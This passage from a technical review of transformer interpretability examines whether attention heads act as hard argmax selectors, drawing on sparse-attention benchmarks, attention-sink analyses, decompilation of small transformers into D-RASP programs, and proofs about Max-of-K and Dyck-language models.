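The encoder did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that hard attention may make the encoder too difficult to train, or that a word in the encoder may need information from more positions than the layer has heads. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

In *AxFormer*, Nagarajan, Sen and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-type models for tasks such as question answering, then replaced soft attention with hard attention one layer at a time. They kept a replacement only if it lowered the validation loss and helped on more than half of the validation examples. Hard attention in selected layers improved accuracy, but using it in every layer reduced accuracy.

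Their "hard" attention kept the 30 highest-scoring positions, so it would not change attention on inputs of 30 tokens or fewer. They also searched for layers where the replacement improves the model, but testing an interpretation would require finding layers where it changes nothing. Still, the experiment shows that layers can differ in how much they depend on low-scoring positions.

### Keeping the top few positions in language models

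Recent work on long inputs asks how many positions a language model needs to read. Top-k attention keeps the k highest-scoring positions and rescales their softmax weights to add up to 1, so k = 1 would be one-hot attention. Lee, Delacour and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Sparse Attention for Memory-Bound Inference*, applied it to two pretrained models without further training. These are their scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

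| Positions kept | DeepSeek, 7B parameters (%) | Llama, 8B parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 1.21 |
| 8 | 72.25 | 41.32 |
| 32 | 86.23 | 72.50 |
| 256 | 88.20 | 78.19 |
| All | 88.75 | 78.06 |

With two positions per head, both models failed almost completely, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, they scored about as well as guessing. One-hot attention in every head would remove even more information. The last restriction is mild for Llama, whose problems and answers averaged only 344 tokens, but even 32 positions were enough to recover most of its accuracy.

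Other experiments found that attending to a small set of positions was enough. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) reports that Llama models reached their normal benchmark performance on questions of about 1,000 tokens when attending to 10 to 15 positions. *Preliminary Study on the Promises and Challenges of Native Top-k Sparse Attention* (2025) finds that top-k attention can match or beat full attention while the model generates its answer, even if k is a small share of the input.

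Differences in tasks and methods may explain much of the contrast. Most of the benchmarks in *Exploiting Sparsity* are multiple-choice, whereas a GSM8K solution takes many steps, and an early mistake can make the later steps wrong. *Exploiting Sparsity* also starts from keys and values computed in advance and lets newly generated tokens attend fully to one another, while Lee and colleagues applied the restriction to both the prompt and the answer.

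Lee and colleagues also tested layers one at a time. Each head in the tested layer read a single position, chosen at random according to its attention weights, while the other layers used many samples. This restriction barely affected accuracy in some layers and destroyed it in others. Layers 12 to 18 were the most sensitive in the DeepSeek model, while only the first layer was extremely sensitive in Llama.

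Random sampling differs from taking the argmax, which always selects the position with the most weight. A head with 90 per cent of its weight on one position samples that position nine times out of ten, while a head with diffuse attention returns an almost arbitrary value. If performance holds up when a layer uses sampling, the layer may have sharp heads, or its output may not matter much for the task.

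The sensitivity of Llama's first layer is consistent with other evidence. *Exploiting Sparsity* reports that attention entropy falls considerably after the first layer in Llama models. *Kascade* (2025), a method for faster inference, always uses full attention in the first layer. In tests of a Llama model on questions that require combining several facts, keeping the top 2.5 per cent of positions matched the accuracy of full attention. In an 8,000-token input, that is still 200 positions per head.

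Low-scoring positions may matter more in some tasks than in others. Lee and colleagues compared top-k attention with a sampling method that gives the same output as full attention on average. With inputs of about 8,000 tokens, full attention answered 68.6 per cent of multi-step questions correctly, compared with 60.8 per cent when keeping the top 64 positions and 67.2 per cent when drawing 64 samples. The uncertainty was about 4 points either way, so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive.

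The samples often repeated positions. On similar inputs, 64 samples covered only about 22 different positions, so sampling did at least as well as top-k attention while reading fewer positions. One plausible reason is that top-k attention always drops the same low-scoring positions, while sampling occasionally includes some of them. If many of these positions carry related information, their combined effect can be large even though no single one matters much.

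### Training a model to use fewer positions

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained existing language models further to work with very few connections between positions. For each pair of positions, the model computes a probability from the query and key, then opens a gate with that probability. An open gate leaves the softmax weight unchanged, and a closed one sets it to zero. Training reduces the expected number of open gates while holding the prediction loss near a chosen target.

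| Model | Connections kept | Loss before | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.22% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.44% | 2.25 | 2.29 |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. An increase of 0.02 in the loss raises perplexity, a standard measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by about 2 per cent, and an increase of 0.04 raises it by about 4 per cent.

The GPT-2 inputs were 64 tokens long. Even if the percentage counts all 64 × 64 cells of the attention map, only about nine connections per head remain, so a typical head passes on nothing for most positions. Argmax can't describe this, because it always selects one source. The surviving connections also keep their softmax weights, so a position with a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.3 times its value.

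Draye and colleagues show that a nearby model can predict almost as well with very sparse attention, and they conclude that much of the computation in attention is redundant. But further training changed the models' parameters and could have moved information to the surviving connections, so the small attention weights in the original models may still have been useful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists the need for fine-tuning as the main limitation of this approach.

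Draye and colleagues also say that imposing top-k attention on an already trained model breaks it. The GSM8K results for two positions agree with this claim, but the results for larger k show that it is too general.

Hard attention can also be part of training from the start. In *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), a head selects the latest position whose key exactly matches its query, and returns zero if there is none. A language model with 77 million parameters began with a smooth version of this operation, which training gradually hardened. Late in training, the smooth and exact versions had almost the same loss. Without gradual hardening, no query ever matched a key, and the final loss was 5.50 instead of 3.54.

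### Attention sinks and the size of values

A small weight can have a large effect, as in the head with a value of −20. The reverse happens in attention sinks, where the top position, often the first token, can receive most of the weight but contribute very little because its value vector is small. For example, if a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token, with a value of 0.01, and 0.1 on another token, with a value of 5, the first token contributes 0.009 to the output and the other contributes 0.5.

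Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a simple correction, multiplying each attention weight by the norm (length) of its value vector. In the example, this makes the other token the main contributor. The norm should be measured after the head's output matrix transforms the value vector, since later layers receive the transformed version.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured such contributions in models that process images and text. In most of the model families that had sinks, image sinks received 29 to 77 per cent of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16 per cent of the output's norm. Removing them hardly changed the output's direction. In Gemma-4, however, the sinks in some layers had values of ordinary size, and the model depended on those sinks. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026)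 also notes that a sink with a large value can dominate a head's output.

A sink can let a head contribute nothing when there is nothing to retrieve. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that a head with all its weight on a sink outputs exactly zero only if the sink's value vector is zero. The same head can still do useful work at positions where it attends elsewhere, so a high average weight on the first token doesn't show that a head is inactive.

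Norms don't measure direction, though. Suppose three positions have the values (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1), with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Multiplying each weight by the norm of its value gives 1.2, 1.2 and 0.2, which makes the third position look unimportant. But the first two weighted values cancel, so the output, (0, 0.2), comes entirely from the third.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, address this by measuring how much each weighted value points in the direction of the output. Their measure is the attention weight times the relative norm of the value times the cosine of the angle between the value and the output. In the example it gives 0, 0 and 1. They then calculated how much of the variation in this measure other quantities explain in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

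| Quantity | First token (%) | Other tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8 | 45 |
| Weight × relative norm | 16 | 58 |
| Weight × cosine | 61 | 83 |

The cosine is part of the measure, so these percentages don't prove that the measure is correct. Setting the values of selected tokens to zero gives stronger evidence. In four language models, zeroing the tokens that ranked highest by contribution weight did the most damage, and zeroing those that ranked lowest did the least. Weighting by norm was less reliable, and raw attention weights were the least reliable. Cunningham and Muça Cirone left sinks out of this comparison.

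A position with a contribution of zero can still affect the output. If we remove the first position in the three-position example without rescaling the other weights, the output changes from (0, 0.2) to (−1.2, 0.2), because the first position had been cancelling another one.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that sinks do something similar, by cancelling some of the unwanted signal that many small weights would otherwise add up to. They found that the sink's value tended to point away from the other tokens' values, which tended to point in a shared direction. As they scaled the sink's value towards zero in most layers of the Llama model, perplexity rose steadily.

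*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing heads with strong first-token sinks one at a time had very little effect on MMLU accuracy in three models. This is compatible with Cunningham and Muça Cirone's finding, because they changed the sink's value across many layers and measured perplexity, which can detect smaller changes than accuracy can.

Value norms also don't show whether an argmax reading is accurate, because its error depends on how much the other values differ from the value at the position with the most weight. If every position holds the same large value, each contributes in proportion to its weight, yet the argmax gives exactly the right output.

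### What a sound test reports

A test of an argmax interpretation should replace the weights of each head separately, then those of all the heads it covers at once. One head can compensate for another, so two replacements that are harmless separately may do damage together. Errors in early layers also change the scores in later layers, which can change which positions score highest. Most layers of Llama could be limited to one sample per head with little harm when the change was made in one layer at a time, but its GSM8K score was 1.3 per cent with two samples per head in every layer.

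It should also compare one-hot attention with averages over the top few positions, because one-hot attention can fail for different reasons. Here are the outputs for the earlier example with six positions, where positions 2 and 4 tie for the top score:

| Positions kept | Equal weights | Rescaled softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Top one, leftmost | 10 | 10 |
| Top two | 6 | 6 |
| Top three | 10.67 | 8.18 |
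| All six | 7 | 7.58 |

If an equal average over the top k positions preserves a model's behaviour where one-hot attention doesn't, the head combines those positions rather than selecting one. If only the softmax weights rescaled over those positions work, their relative sizes matter too. If neither works until k is large, the head relies on many low-scoring positions. Some programs extracted from trained transformers keep their softmax weights for similar reasons.

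The results should include how often the original and simplified models agree, both on inputs like those in training and on unfamiliar ones. They should also cover longer inputs, where dilution can weaken the original head without changing its top position. If one-hot attention restores the correct answer on a long input, the original head probably gave the right position the most weight but gave too much to the others. If the error remains, the head may give the most weight to the wrong position, or the fault may lie elsewhere in the model. In the flip-flop task, this comparison could help distinguish errors caused by diffuse attention from errors caused by sharp attention to the wrong instruction.

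## Algorithms recovered from small transformers: selection, averaging and diffuse attention

One-hot replacement tests an interpretation of a head that someone has already chosen. Another approach recovers the whole algorithm from the trained weights, including what each head contributes. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) do this for small transformers built like GPT-2. They translate each model into D-RASP ("Decompiled RASP"), a relative of C-RASP that keeps softmax in its attention step, so the translation doesn't assume that attention is either hard or uniform.

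### Translating a transformer into a program

A D-RASP program starts with two variables at each position, one for the token and one for the position number. Both are one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 and 0 everywhere else. Four operations build on them:

- "Select" computes attention scores from chosen variables.
- "Aggregate" applies softmax to the scores and averages a variable with the resulting weights.
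- An element-wise operation transforms the variables at one position, as a feed-forward layer does.
- "Project" turns a variable into scores for the possible outputs.

An average of one-hot token vectors is a histogram. For the tokens a, b, a, c, a head with uniform attention returns 0.5 for a and 0.25 each for b and c. With weights of 0.01, 0.97, 0.01 and 0.01, it returns 0.02 for a, 0.97 for b and 0.01 for c. Counting and selecting are the same operation with different weights, and an argmax reading replaces either histogram with a one-hot vector.

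In a transformer's first layer, each vector is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, each computed from such a sum, so it expands into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes a "select" line in the recovered program. The head's output also splits into an average of tokens and an average of positions, which later layers receive as separate variables.

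Layer normalisation prevents the pieces from being treated separately, because its divisor depends on all of them. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a fixed linear operation can replace each layer normalisation with negligible effect on the model's behaviour. They prove that if the replacement is exact, the D-RASP program computes the same function as the transformer.

The full program is usually far too long to read, because every route through the network has its own variable. The program for finding the most frequent letter in a string has 56 lines for a model with one layer and four heads, and 16,201,616 lines for one with four layers and four heads.

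### Pruning and the 90 per cent criterion

Huang and colleagues shorten the program by giving each connection a trainable gate. Closing a gate replaces the connection's signal with a learned constant, so the connection no longer carries information about the input. Training rewards closed gates and penalises changes in the model's output. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the method first prunes connections between whole components, then splits the remaining connections into separate routes. Both programs for the most frequent letter shrink to three lines, and the shortened programs are equivalent.

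The method then replaces the remaining operations, where possible, with simple ones from a library, such as "attend where the key equals the query". The entries in the library's score matrices are multiplied by 10,000, so a matching position gets practically all the weight.

A program counts as faithful if, on at least 90 per cent of random inputs of up to 150 tokens, it makes the same prediction as the original model at every scored position. If a program differed independently on one prediction in a thousand, it would fully match the model on only about 90 per cent of inputs that require 100 predictions. The criterion still tolerates rare errors like those in the flip-flop task.

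### Which models yielded programs

Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. For each task, they kept the model that generalised best:

| Tasks | Model generalised | Of these, decompiled | Model did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The five failures among generalising models include the models for Dyck-1 with a maximum depth of 3 and for a version of the flip-flop language. All five models depended on the non-linear part of layer normalisation.

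These counts alone are weak evidence about hard selection. Three of the nine programs for formal languages use no attention. In one of these three languages, each string is some a's, then some b's, and so on up to e, so the current letter alone determines which symbols may follow.

The link between generalising and yielding a program was also weaker when Huang and colleagues trained ten models with different seeds for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. On a task that interleaves three MAJORITY problems, none of the ten models generalised, but two yielded programs. When the task was to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats, all ten generalised, but only seven yielded programs.

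Whether a model can be decompiled depends partly on the test inputs. Six models were almost perfect at training lengths but failed on the longest inputs, where a faithful program would have to reproduce their errors. When Huang and colleagues required programs to match the models only on inputs of up to 50 tokens, three of the six could be decompiled. The other three still could not, so a model can be accurate without having a short program of this kind.

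### Copying selects one position

The program for copying a string without repeated tokens is an induction head. Suppose the input is 14 23 6 9 and the model has just written 23. The first attention step stores at each position the token immediately before it. The second step finds the position whose stored token matches the current token, 23. That position contains 6, so the head retrieves 6 as the next output.

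Treating attention as argmax loses almost nothing here, because the tokens are unique and only one can match. When the library's near-hard scores replaced the learned ones, the program agreed with the original model on 94 per cent of inputs and gave the correct answer on essentially all inputs. The pruned program with learned scores had 92 per cent agreement and 93 per cent accuracy.

Uniqueness matters for this result. In random strings over two symbols, every symbol has many earlier matches, and none of the models learned to copy these strings at longer lengths. The strings without repeated pairs fall in between. One program for copying them adds two scores, one for matching the current symbol and one for matching the symbol before it. Many positions match one of the two symbols, but only one position matches both, so its score must be high enough to outweigh all the partial matches together.

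### Counting reads a histogram

To find the most frequent letter, the three-line program averages all the visible tokens with equal weight and sends the resulting histogram straight to the output. If the input is "banana" with a start marker before it and a separator after it, the separator attends to eight positions. Its histogram gives 3/8 to a, 2/8 to n and 1/8 to b, so the program outputs a.

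All eight positions tie for the highest weight. Unique-hard attention would return the start marker if it broke ties to the left and the separator if it broke them to the right, and neither is a letter. Average-hard attention would keep the entire histogram. The model still gives a sharp answer because the projection magnifies the difference between 3/8 and 2/8 before the final softmax, so a sharp prediction doesn't show that any head selected sharply.

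The program for Dyck-1 with a maximum depth of 4 also uses uniform attention. After the string "((()", the histogram is

start marker 1/5, opening brackets 3/5, closing brackets 1/5

As in Hayakawa and Sato's construction, the start marker's share of the attention weight serves as a unit of measurement. The opening brackets receive 2/5 more weight than the closing ones, which is two units, so the depth is 2. The feed-forward layer allows another opening bracket if the difference is below four units, a closing bracket if it is positive, and the end of the string if it is zero. After 150 brackets, the start marker receives less than one per cent of the weight. Dropping small weights as noise would remove this share, which the model still needs to tell depth 3 from depth 4.

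Some heads select a group of positions and then average over it. In the interleaved MAJORITY task, the bits of three strings alternate, so the first string occupies positions 1, 4, 7 and so on. One extracted program attends to every third position and computes the proportion of 1s there. It agrees with the model it was extracted from on 97 per cent of inputs. Average-hard attention is the right simplification for this head, because uniform attention would mix the three strings and argmax would keep only one bit.

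### Sorting uses diffuse attention as a signal

In the sorting task, the model receives numbers such as 10 15 4 9 and writes 4 9 10 15 followed by an end marker. At each number the model has written, an attention head gives the highest scores to slightly larger numbers. The scores fall off for much larger numbers and are low and nearly the same for equal or smaller ones.

To see how this works, suppose a number that is larger by m scores 8 − m/2 and everything else scores 0. (The learned scores are less regular.) The head then returns these histograms at the beginning and end of the output:

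| Last number written | Markers | 4 | 9 | 10 | 15 | Correct next output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 9 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | end marker |

After the 4, the head puts 40 per cent of its weight outside the right position. Reading the head as an argmax still gives the right result, because the feed-forward layer that follows keeps only the largest entry of the histogram.

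After the 15, no larger number exists, and the even spread of attention carries that information. When no number has a decisively high share, the feed-forward layer outputs the end marker. Argmax would instead pick one position on the basis of tiny score differences. If it picked a number, the later layer would receive a confident signal to write that number, and the list wouldn't end. (If it picked the start marker, the model would probably stop correctly, because the feed-forward layer also treats a large share for that marker as a reason to end.)

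Argmax therefore describes the same head well at almost every step, but not at the last one. A test that averaged over all predictions could easily miss this, since only one output in each list depends on the diffuse pattern. The final program is also only just faithful, with 90 per cent agreement.

A head can signal a token's absence without diffuse attention. In one formal language, each string contains exactly one d, with different letters allowed before and after it. The program for this language attends to the d once it has appeared. In its output matrix, attention to the start marker means that no d has appeared yet, so argmax would preserve this head's signal.

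### What training finds on MAJORITY

Huang and colleagues' results for ordinary MAJORITY come close to the hand-built solution, which sets the query and key weights to zero. All ten seeds gave the same program, which computes a histogram of the bits and outputs the more common one.

An informal forum post describes a different learned solution in a much smaller model. The model had a single head, no feed-forward layer and one-dimensional embeddings, and it averaged the head's outputs over all positions before classifying the string. Ten runs with the Adam optimiser all reached perfect accuracy on 301-bit strings after training only on 11-bit strings. None learned uniform attention. Attention scores were about 0.55 between equal bits and about −0.55 between different bits. This gap of 1.10 meant that each position gave a matching bit about three times as much weight as a non-matching one.

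We can check that this works. Represent a 1 as +1 and a 0 as −1, and take a string with six 1s and five 0s. The head returns

at each 1: (3 × 6 − 5) / (3 × 6 + 5) = 0.565

at each 0: (6 − 3 × 5) / (6 + 3 × 5) = −0.429

The average over all 11 positions is 0.113, which is correctly positive. Uniform attention gives 1/11, or 0.091, so the learned pattern separates this narrow majority slightly better. The calculation depends only on the proportion of 1s, so it works at any length.

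It also suggests why the gap was 1.10. Let a be the ratio between the two weights and t = 1/(1 + a). When the numbers of 1s and 0s are nearly equal, the output changes with the proportion of 1s at a rate of

2 + 4t − 8t²

This is greatest at t = 1/4, where a = 3 and the score gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. Training may have settled on the gap that makes close votes easiest to tell apart, though a match in one tiny model doesn't prove it.

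The result is weak evidence about attention in general, partly because it has not been peer reviewed and partly because the model's final averaging step can do all the counting without the head. With argmax attention, every 1 would return +1 and every 0 would return −1, and averaging these would still give 1/11. In Huang and colleagues' models, the answer comes from a single position, so the head has to collect the counts.

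### Proving that a model finds the maximum

Extracted programs are evaluated by how often they agree with the model, but some models are simple enough that bounds on their accuracy can be proved. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained on Max-of-K, the task of finding the largest of K numbers. The paper develops 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and applies them to models from 151 random seeds. A more faithful understanding of a model's mechanism led to tighter bounds.

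A simple version of the task shows why such a proof can't rely on argmax. Suppose one head scores each number by its size, so that a number one larger scores higher by g, and the model outputs the number with the largest total weight. For the input 30, 29, 29, 29, 29, the weight on 30 is

1 / (1 + 4·exp(−g))

With g = 1, this is 0.40, and the four 29s together get 0.60, so the model wrongly answers 29. An argmax reading predicts the right answer for any g above zero, but the model is right only if g exceeds ln 4 (about 1.39), or ln(K − 1) in general.

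A proof therefore has to bound the weight outside the maximum on the worst possible input, which in this example has K − 1 copies of the number just below the maximum. Understanding how the head works makes the proof short, because only one such input has to be checked for each maximum above the smallest number. With 64 possible numbers and K = 5, that takes 63 comparisons, while an exhaustive test would cover about a billion inputs.

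Trained weights aren't this regular. Gross and colleagues identify compounding "structureless" errors as a key obstacle to compact proofs. If a model has 100 deviations of 0.01 with random signs, they usually add up to about 0.1. A proof that uses only the size of each deviation has to allow for a total of 1.

### Different attention patterns for the same task

Transformers can solve a task perfectly with different attention patterns. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied two-layer transformers on Dyck languages of bounded depth with several kinds of bracket. The obvious solution is a head that attends to the last unmatched opening bracket, like the head whose attention Friedman and colleagues replaced with its argmax.

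Wen and colleagues assume that the first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on its kind and depth, and ask which second layers can predict perfectly at every length. A matched pair such as [] doesn't affect what may follow it, so the contributions of its two brackets must cancel. If they didn't, inserting enough matched pairs would outweigh everything else in the head's output. This balance is necessary under mild conditions, and sufficient with suitable embeddings and a large enough feed-forward part.

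Uniform attention can satisfy it. Let the opening round bracket have the value x, the closing one −x, and the square brackets y and −y. After "([]", the values add up to

x + y − y = x

which leaves only the unmatched round bracket. In the full construction, the values also depend on depth, so the feed-forward part can find the most deeply nested unmatched bracket. Layer normalisation removes the factor of 1/n from averaging. The head has given the crucial bracket no more weight than any other.

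A bracket pair can also cancel under other attention patterns. For example, a head can give an opening bracket three times as much weight as its partner if the partner's value is three times as large. The ratio of the weights only has to be the same for every closing bracket that attends to the pair. The attention map alone therefore can't show whether the pair cancels.

Training produces this variety in practice. Wen and colleagues trained one-head models on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, and all of them were at least 97 per cent accurate on similar strings. They then compared the second-layer attention maps of 40 random initialisations on one string, adding up the squared differences over all cells:

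| Models compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Trained, with position embeddings | 2.20 |
| Trained, without position embeddings | 2.27 |
| Trained, with the first layer fixed in advance | 0.24 |
| Random attention maps | 2.85 |

Ordinary trained models differed from one another almost as much as random maps. Fixing the first layer removed most of the variation, perhaps because it left the second layer fewer ways to solve the task.

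The models' behaviour was easier to predict from how completely matched pairs of brackets cancelled than from whether the attention pattern looked meaningful. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, models tended to be less accurate when the pairs cancelled poorly. A training penalty that encouraged cancellation improved accuracy at these lengths.

Friedman and colleagues' success with one-hot attention on familiar bracket structures therefore applies to the models they trained, and other models may solve a Dyck task without any such head. In another variant, Huang and colleagues' program for a maximum depth of 2 gives opening and closing brackets unequal weights. It was perfect on strings of up to 150 tokens, although Wen and colleagues' analysis suggests that such an imbalance could cause errors on much longer strings.

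This problem affects decompilation less than it affects reading attention maps, because decompilation recovers the scores, the values and the later layers together. Decompilation also shows that models can solve the same task in different ways. Huang and colleagues extracted four different programs from nine models that copied a string backwards. In one model for copying strings without repeated pairs, the program changed late in training, although accuracy stayed about the same. An earlier version added two separate matching scores, while the final version first combined three neighbouring tokens in the feed-forward layer.

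### Compiled and discrete transformers

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns a RASP program into transformer weights. Several groups have since tried to recover the original programs from Tracr models. These models are useful for checking interpretability methods because the original program is known. But a compiled head that selects one position does so because the programmer and the compiler specified it, so these models aren't evidence of which attention patterns gradient descent tends to produce.

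Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used hand-coded transformers in this way. They wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. They generated 100 variants of each program, all at least 96 per cent accurate, and their method for comparing internal representations distinguished the six algorithms. The experiment confirms that either sorting or counting can produce high accuracy, but it does not show which one an ordinary model would learn.

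Other researchers train transformers whose attention weights and internal representations are discrete by design, such as Friedman, Wettig and Chen's Transformer Programs and the later Discrete Transformer. Here training does choose the algorithm, but only among those that the architecture permits. We learn nothing from finding that a head reads one position if the architecture allows it to read only one. If the trained model succeeds, hard selection is enough for the task, and training can find such a solution when the architecture allows no other. A softmax model could still solve the same task by averaging, or by using diffuse attention as a signal, as the sorting model does.

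A milder form of this problem affects D-RASP. Because the library multiplies its scores by 10,000, any library operation that looks for a match performs nearly hard selection, whatever the original head did. High agreement after the replacement shows that hard selection is sufficient, but finding out whether the original head used it requires checking the learned scores separately. Huang and colleagues did this for copying without repeated tokens. When they rounded the learned score matrices without using the library, the matrices showed much the same patterns, and the learned scores were often large. Across all the extracted programs, library operations could replace only 34 per cent of the "select" steps, and some of those replacements were uniform.
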